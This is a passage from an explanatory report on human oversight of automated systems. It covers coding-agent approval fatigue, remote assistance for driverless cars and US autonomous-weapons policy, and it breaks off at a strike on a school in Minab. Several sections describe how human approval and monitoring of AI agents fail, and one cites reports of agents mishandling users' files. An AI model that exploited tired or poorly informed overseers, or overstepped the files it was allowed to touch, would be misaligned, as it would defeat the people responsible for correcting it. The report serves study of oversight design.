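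Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on far less evidence than the full set of comparisons. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The result is close enough to the earlier one that there is no good evidence of a decline, but there doesn't seem to have been any improvement either.

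Reviews of health care can be more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of 140 studies reported benefits from teams of people and AI. Much of the disagreement between reviews probably comes from what they compare the team with. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' work, but teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. A hospital that is legally obliged to have a doctor decide will care whether AI improves the doctor's work, while one that is free to choose should care whether the team does better than either alone.

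Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to people. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, *g* was −0.31. When they received both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero.

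None of the studies compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. An explanation based on feedback does fit what Kahneman and Klein say about the conditions for reliable intuition. But if people need feedback to be useful, many real supervisors are poorly placed to help, because they rarely find out whether a stop was necessary. Experiments without feedback may therefore resemble real supervisors' jobs fairly closely, even if they are a poor test of what people could do.

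### Approving what software agents do

Programmers now supervise machines every day. A coding agent can write and run software by itself, but in the most cautious setting it needs the programmer's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. That puts the programmer in the loop many times an hour.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests. This proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are capable of saying no.

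In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and at some point replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

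Anthropic makes the checker and was arguing for turning it on by default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Programmers protecting their own files would presumably do better, but probably not enough to close a gap of 75 points.

In the article's data, the testers caught only six commands that the checker let through. Adding every tester's judgement to the checker would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. This small gain doesn't account for any safe commands the testers would have refused.

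Supervision can also fail because a request tells the reviewer too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

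Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write were about as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more tired of requests.

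Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, or, in this report's terms, from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

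In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it is about to run something risky. People seem to be much better at noticing that the work isn't what they wanted than at spotting a dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones. This is decent support for the argument from context, since the programmer knows what the software is for and the agent may not.

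*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns that someone who keeps approving the same kind of request may be doing so out of fatigue rather than agreement. A system that learned its user's preferences from those approvals would ask less often about the requests the user had stopped reading.

### Bad oversight or bad design

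In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued from evidence like this that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that many policies require. These policies allow an agency to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argued that this requirement does harm because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Wilson and colleagues quote his claim that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

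Others reply that these are failures of design. Gaube and colleagues agree that bad oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. But they think oversight can work if the overseers have suitable training, enough time, a clear task and a system that shows them what they need to see.

There is good evidence that the set-up affects how well people supervise a machine. Parasuraman's participants missed most of the faults or noticed nearly all of them, depending on what else they had to do. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, those who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. People's abilities were presumably much the same in each case, so the difference came from the set-up.

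Good design has limits, though. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. In the researchers' redesigned interface, a filter for choosing conversations made the job more interesting, and a way to share examples gave the tutors some sense of company. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, and for most of the term they were right to. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect the assistant, and used it to update the system only once.

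Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to rely on human oversight would first have to present evidence that its overseers can do the job. Without that evidence, it couldn't use the algorithm. Agencies could still improve the design to pass this test, so anyone who believes that better design can fix the problem should have no objection to it.

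## Dividing work between people and machines

How well people supervise a machine depends a lot on which parts of the job they get. In 1951 a US National Research Council committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, to help divide the work in a planned air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a version of the list. Machines are faster, stronger and more consistent. People are better at correcting errors, coping with variation and reasoning from examples to a general conclusion. A designer could assign each task in a job to whichever is listed as better at it.

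Parts of the 1951 list still hold, since machines still don't get tired the way people do. But the list rates machines as poor at recognising patterns, which was true then and is now badly wrong for images and speech. Designing a control room around that rating would leave people doing work that machines now do better.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer. The table groups some of them and adds the person's position relative to the loop.

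| Level | What the computer does | Person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Suggests all the options, a few, or one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it chooses | On the loop, if the action can still be undone |
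| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Level 6 covers very different arrangements, because the veto period can be anything from four seconds, which is too short for a person to investigate, to an hour or more.

Different parts of a machine's work can have different levels of automation, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Indian Naval Academy's rescue drones, for example, scan the sea and spot what may be people by themselves, but an operator decides whether to drop the lifebuoy.

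There is decent evidence that the division matters. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people less able to cope when the automation failed. This effect was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. A display that marks every possible swimmer therefore leaves the supervisor better able to cope with its errors than one that also shows where to send the drone.

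### Uncertainty as a guide

Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, proposes that people should do more of the work as uncertainty grows. The proposal builds on a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge.

Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, and an autopilot does it better than a pilot because its sensors are reliable and errors show up at once. Driverless mining trucks follow the same path so consistently that engineers had to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road. Following the manual when an engine light comes on is a rule-based task. Computers can do a lot of this work, but someone has to recognise which rule applies. A route planner can also send a vehicle towards an accident that is missing from its data.

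Knowledge matters when no rule fits. After an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain had to decide between gliding to an airport and landing in the Hudson River. He chose the river, and the flight computer helped hold the right speed and angle. Cummings adds a fourth category, expertise, for people who have used their knowledge in many different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

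Cummings's evidence for teamwork includes a search task in which one operator controlled several robots. In the best case, letting the operator coach the automated planner produced results 50% better than letting the planner work alone.

The rule doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. The machine may lack a fact that a person could supply, such as the presence of volunteers on a riverbank, or the outcome may depend on chance or on things nobody can know. Whether a defendant will miss a court date is very uncertain, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges who overrode an algorithm on this question made the results worse. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also imply that intuition is least reliable in irregular environments, which is roughly where Cummings wants more of it.

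A machine's uncertainty is a reason to seek help, but only from a person who is likely to know better. Cummings considered expertise to be beyond computers "for now", and in 2014 one of the examples of progress was a program that recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy.

### Why tasks do not separate cleanly

Bradshaw and colleagues object to dividing tasks according to who is better at them, because automating one task changes the others. A household robot may do many chores by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, check on it and deal with its mistakes. This work takes different skills from cleaning, so comparing how well people and robots clean leaves those skills out.

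The "law of stretched systems", from David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, holds that people use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. If drones can land themselves, their supervisor will probably get more drones to oversee instead of a lighter workload.

Levels of automation are hard to apply to a mission because many functions run at once, and who does each of them can change from minute to minute. Bradshaw and colleagues quote a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which recommended that the Pentagon stop debating how to define the levels.

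*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from DroneResponse, the river-search system. A drone has found someone in the water and could drop a flotation device. But if a rescue boat is about to arrive, a device dropped there could get in the way. The drone has the victim's location and the responders know about the boat, so the decision needs information from both, which is missed by asking only whether people or drones are better at delivering flotation devices.

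People and machines can also undo each other's work. Suppose a drone flies low beside a river, and sunlight reflected off the water causes its altitude sensor to misread. A safety routine starts to land the drone. The supervisor sends it back up, the drone resumes control, and the same thing happens. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest detecting such cycles and limiting the drone's autonomy until the supervisor restores it.

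The objection is a good reason to design the whole job at once, including how the people and machines communicate. But somebody still has to allocate decisions, such as by determining whether the drone must have a person's approval before it drops the device.

### When a machine should ask

Deferral means that a machine hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. A simple rule for when to do this is to ask if

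*L* × (*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) > *c*

where *L* is the loss from an error, *p*ₘ is the machine's probability of error in this case, *p*ₕ is the person's, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 and referring a decision to a person causes a loss of 5. If the machine would be wrong 3% of the time and the person 1%, referral reduces the expected loss from errors by 1,000 × 0.02, or 20, so the machine should refer the decision. If the person is overloaded and wrong 2.8% of the time, referral reduces that loss by only 2, so the machine should decide by itself. Referral is worthwhile only when the person's error rate is below 2.5%.

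The machine is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so a rule based only on the machine's confidence would get one of them wrong. The person's error rate also has to be measured under realistic conditions. Someone who sees the machine's answer first may tend to accept it because of automation bias, and then *p*ₕ will be closer to *p*ₘ than it would be if the person were tested alone.

The oldest method of deferral passes a case to a person when the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out how a recognition program should trade errors against refusals to answer. A confidence threshold works if the person is about equally good at every kind of case. Newer methods also learn which cases the person is good at. They use records of the machine's inputs, the person's decisions and the right answers to predict whether the person or the machine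 is more likely to be right about a new case. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialize in the cases it will keep.

Suppose a search drone classifies 1,000 pictures and gets 30 wrong, including 20 of the 100 pictures with glare on the water. A person would get 1% of pictures wrong, with or without glare, and the costs are the same as before.

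| Who decides | Errors | Requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone decides everything | 30 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Person decides everything | 10 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Person decides the pictures with glare | 11 | 100 | 11,500 |

Having the drone ask only about glare requires the least work from the person, sparing them 900 requests. But ten of the drone's errors remain, in pictures where it detects nothing unusual.

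In some of these cases, the drone may lack context. A deferral rule can use only the information the drone receives, so the drone will treat two pictures the same way if it cannot tell them apart. It cannot refer one to the supervisor because the figure is a volunteer and handle the other itself because the figure is the missing person. With enough corrected mistakes, it could learn that figures in bright vests are often false alarms and refer all of them to the supervisor, but it still could not tell which ones were false alarms. In the first search with volunteers, it might not have learned even that pattern. A supervisor who can speak up without being asked is therefore still useful, however well the machine has learned to defer.

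DroneResponse uses two scores to decide when to request human input: the image classifier's confidence, and a reliability score that accounts for image noise and how far the situation differs from the training data. If nobody answers within a set time, the system logs the failure and returns the decision to the drone. This may be sensible when the choice is whether to follow a floating object, but it would be a poor arrangement for anything the drone shouldn't do without permission.

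### How many machines one person can supervise

Requests take up somebody's time, which limits how many machines a person can look after. Engineers call this number the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to give it the help it needs. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise. If each drone can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 11, because the supervisor can help ten other drones during those ten minutes.

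This assumes that help arrives immediately. In practice a drone may have to queue while the supervisor deals with another, and the supervisor may take a while to notice a problem and understand it. With a total waiting time of *WT*, the formula becomes

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 30 while the supervisor assesses its situation, the number of drones one person can supervise (the fan-out) drops from 11 to 6.

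Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found in a simulation that including the time vehicles wait for their operator lowered the predicted number one operator could control by up to 67%. Most of the waiting time came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator mainly handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Making drones more independent therefore helps less than a formula that ignores waiting time implies, because people lose track of drones that seldom need their attention.

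Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise in actual systems are often around ten. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to twelve robots. In preliminary studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Launching a drone after charging took about 5 seconds of the pilot's time, taking manual control about 38 and replanning a route about 51. Launches made up half of the interactions, so these figures imply that one pilot could handle nine to twelve drones.

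The agreement is partly coincidence, since the tasks differed and Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task. A single command that directs a whole group of robots can raise the limit a lot. Exceeding the limit can also be counterproductive. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) built a model to explain earlier findings that each added vehicle contributes less and that total productivity eventually falls.

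### Judgement that runs out

The fan-out formula gives every minute of the supervisor's time equal weight, but the fortieth decision of a shift may be worse than the fourth. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource. In their account, hard decisions use more of it, experienced people use less of it per decision, and rest restores it, so taking a nap is sometimes the sound military decision.

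Wood and Rebera give the example of a commander watching an enemy mobilise, who can handle the present threats but not a second front or sabotage in the rear. They think the default should be to avoid opaque systems, whose workings users cannot see, but that using one can be right if the commander would otherwise have too much to judge well and has no safer way to reduce the load. The commander might let a system sort surveillance images, or intercept incoming missiles under fixed conditions, and save their attention for decisions about people.

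This changes how much the deferral rule should count against asking. Suppose answering a question takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5, and also tires the person enough to raise their error rate by 0.01 percentage points over the next 100 decisions. If each error is a loss of 1,000, the tiredness adds an expected loss of 10, for a total of 15. A question that saves 20 is still worth asking, but one that saves 12 is not, although it would be if only the effort counted. A machine that asks about every small doubt may tire the person and make their judgement worse when a serious one arises.

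The comparison with a resource is loose. In a 2016 replication, 23 laboratories tested the once-popular psychological theory that self-control gets used up like fuel, and they found almost no effect. Wood and Rebera's argument depends only on the claim that tired and overloaded people make worse decisions, which is well supported. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused dangerous commands less often after they had answered many requests.

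A bigger difficulty is that Wood and Rebera rely on commanders to notice their own exhaustion. They recognise that this takes honesty and courage, and would keep opaque systems away from people who lack those qualities. But exhaustion can impair the judgement needed to recognise it. It would be safer to set limits in advance, such as a cap on requests per hour and a handover to a colleague after a fixed time. A commander's own sense of fatigue should still be treated as a reason to stop earlier.

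### Designing for the judgement people have

If people are there to supply context, they need a way to give it to the machine. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe responders telling the drones that the victim is wearing a red sweater, or that someone reported a sighting in a particular part of the search area, which the vision software and route planner can then use. A supervisor with only "confirm" and "reject" buttons could correct repeated false detections but could not tell the system that there are volunteers on the bank. The coaching result that Cummings cites is some evidence that such channels help, but designers can offer only the kinds of message they have thought of, so free text or a radio is worth including.

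People whose role is to provide foresight should see a machine's plans and goals before it starts work. A supervisor learns very little from a request to launch one drone, but can easily spot the problem in a plan that shows every battery flat by dusk. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected its plans far more often than its requests for permission, though the plans may have contained more to object to. People can also apply their foresight while training a machine, as in MONA, but a supervisor often learns the relevant facts only on the day the machine does the work.

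Supervisors who rely on tacit knowledge need the right to stop the machine first and give reasons later. If they have to justify a hunch before acting on it, they may lose valuable seconds or talk themselves out of it. The evidence for this is indirect. Listing reasons made students' ratings of jam less accurate, but that task was not an emergency. There is a precedent at Toyota, where an assembly worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix it in time. Such a right only makes sense where stopping is fairly safe. A drone can usually hover, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident.

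The organisation should still log these stops and let people record that they cannot explain one. If the form requires a reason, the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people will give a convincing one whether or not it is true. A blank is more useful than an invented reason, because someone can later compare the unexplained stops with what happened and look for a pattern. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, already records every session in which a person advises a truck and links it to that person's user ID, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). This shows that such logging is practical, but not that it improves judgement.

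There is better evidence for practising on failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who experienced some of the adviser's failures during training checked its later advice more carefully, though this didn't reliably stop them from following bad advice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had found in 2007 that short bursts of practice, with plenty of targets and immediate feedback, helped people to keep finding targets when the targets became rare again. Practice can therefore give people some of the experience they miss when working with a reliable machine, but it is less likely to prepare them for a kind of failure that the trainers haven't imagined.

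Explanations should suit someone who has little time. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 78 online workers each watched one of five videos of a drone search. When two events happened at once, 64% of viewers given brief explanations followed both, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. With about 16 people per video, the difference is only two or three people, so this is weak evidence. Seven people with drone experience watched all the videos, and five accepted a drone's false report that it had found a person.

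The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. That may be true, but the study had no videos without explanations for comparison. Their advice to leave out operational details and show the picture behind a claim is still sensible, because a supervisor can check a picture.

The best evidence on how such features work over time comes from the study of statistics tutors by Faas and colleagues. In week nine, the researchers introduced the filter, the sharing page and four other changes. Tutors could save conversations for later, message students and receive comments on their feedback, and they saw the assistant's behaviour change once in response to what they had written. Afterwards, all but one of the tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the other's rating stayed the same. But they used the new interface for only about three weeks,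 and the study measured how they felt about the work without measuring how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

The study's most useful finding is that the tutors did not know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave, which the interface could not fix. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Software can show overseers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues point out that somebody with authority has to decide what counts as a mistake. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues warn against using this to make the job rewarding. Overseers who learn a subject from the assistant may also learn its errors.

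### Remote help for driverless cars

Remote assistance for driverless cars applies many of these ideas, especially deferral. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. The car starts the exchange by requesting information, and it can use or reject the reply. Aurora's trucks work similarly, and Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example of what might prompt a request.

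The person usually answers a question, clarifies a scene or approves a suggestion. May Mobility told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that an assistant can approve a driving choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The car still controls steering, braking and acceleration. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Some remote staff can move a car themselves. Tesla's can drive one at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported in February 2026 that they had never done so outside training. Agents also help after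 a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, so the average ride can have used no more than 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. The true figure is presumably much lower, since agents must spend some time waiting. Waymo's cars clearly do most of their driving without help, but they could still be making a short request on nearly every trip.

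Markey's office worries about connection delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about four and a half metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a lot to someone steering it remotely. When a person is answering a query from a stopped car, the delay matters much less than the several seconds they need to make sense of an unfamiliar road.

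A wrong answer from a remote agent is a more serious problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to an agent in Novi, Michigan, to check whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent replied "No", according to the NTSB, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. Senator Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had a slow connection. Both are unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents who lack American licences or have the slower connection work overseas.

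The car followed a deferral rule by stopping when its confidence was low and referring the question to a person who should have judged the situation better. But the rule compares only the machine's answer with the person's, and it omits the option of staying put. Waiting behind a bus delays the car by about a minute, while passing one could kill a child. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, the car could require more than a single "No" before moving, such as a second agent's agreement or detection by its own sensors that the stop arms have folded in.

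Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable if an agent suggests driving into a wall the car has detected. It is much less reassuring when the car has requested help because it can't identify what is in front of it, since it then has little basis for rejecting the advice.

Remote assistance can also fail when a car doesn't request help or when too many cars request it at once. If a car's software makes a mistake but assigns high confidence to its decision, the car will not request help, and nobody will correct the mistake unless someone is watching. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and Waymo's cars requested confirmation at so many junctions that a backlog built up and some cars blocked traffic. Fan-out formulas use averages, so they are of little use in planning for an event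 in which hundreds of vehicles need help within the same few minutes. A company has to plan its staffing for such events or enable its cars to cope without an answer and without stopping in the road.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is right, and Waymo's crash record already covers the two together, because its cars had help available. The record can't show how safe the cars would be without that help or with an overloaded agent, which is a good reason to publish how often the cars request help.

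### Oversight beyond the person at the screen

The agent who answered the question about the school bus could correct only that decision. Austin's school district had reported several incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. An agent who handles one request at a time would have difficulty noticing such a pattern.

Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual decisions before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, developers and others review many decisions together and can retrain the system or change the overseers' task. In the compliance layer, people check that the system meets its legal and contractual obligations and can demand changes if it does not. In the school bus case, an agent would answer the car's question in real time. Engineers would study every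 encounter with a bus and rewrite the question if agents kept getting it wrong. A compliance officer could insist on a fix because passing a stopped school bus is illegal.

Each layer needs the right information and the power to act on it, and the layers need to communicate. The statistics tutors could comment on the assistant's answers but could not change its behaviour themselves, and their comments led to only one update. An agent who gets the same confusing question ten times in a week should be able to report it to someone who can change the software.

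Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system, they found that the system had two official overseers and that each could easily leave responsibility to the other. They recommended defining the two roles more clearly, so that neither could assume the other had checked.

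## Rules that require human judgement in weapons and high-risk AI

A compliance officer can insist on human oversight only if a law, contract or policy requires it. Existing rules differ greatly in how much oversight they require. Some require a person to decide each case, while others require only that a person decided to switch the machine on or could have stopped it.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

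The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Its requirement for "appropriate" human judgement therefore doesn't mean that someone must approve every strike, as people often assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required judgement is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can study an area, decide to release a drone there, and leave it to find its own targets. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate"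 a flexible term because the right amount of judgement varies between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent after a particular formation of four enemy tanks on a ridge is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that can already act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. A new policy could change their category without any new engineering.

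The directive is more concrete about equipment and training. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input. This is a kind of deferral rule, and like others it misses confident errors. If a weapon confidently mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher within the intended time and area, the rule doesn't require it to stop or get further input.

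Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works, because the Pentagon has said very little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

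The directive relies mainly on the argument from context, since the commander is supposed to have information the weapon lacks. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to use that information in advance. If a drone starts patrolling a road at noon and refugees arrive at 12:20, the last human decision came before their arrival. The commander therefore also needs foresight, and the limits on time and area are valuable mostly because they reduce how much the commander has to foresee.

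The directive also applies only to weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system. Otherwise, a program that lists buildings for officers to bomb might be exempt from rules that apply to a small armed drone.

### A year of revisions

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how the military picks targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, because a person initiates each action. It forecasts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

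The same document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well be true today, but the doctrine is about the future, and someone still has to decide which decisions are critical.

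On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon had not published an update by early December, although it may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

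Nobody outside government can therefore say what the update contains, but the memorandum gives some hints. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy this definition. The memorandum's accountability clause covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, and holds commanders responsible for protections in those areas, but it does not mention mistaken strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum leaves accountability to the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

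In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the risks, including friendly fire. He also worried that an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, because the United States could then lose access to an ally's bases.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and control them manually if something fails. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch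 a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The records may be the most useful part, because the directive calls for human judgement but provides no way to find out whether that judgement does any good. A log of targets, interventions and near misses would at least make it possible to check. The draft also orders a study of how AI affects soldiers' essential skills, a concern much like Bainbridge's about control rooms. However, the office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The Arms Control Association describes the House version of the bill as sparer, and the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Congress had not settled the final text in early October.

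The Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published an audit on 14 October that compared ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The six principles, from a 2021 memo, stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring but are not binding. The auditors surveyed officials in charge of the projects, which do things like identify targets and process surveillance.

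KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. This could be a good sign, because a team that hasn't looked for risks is more worrying. Ten projects are also a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, since a person cannot correct a system that nobody is watching.

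### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has already tested the assurance that a human decides. A strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

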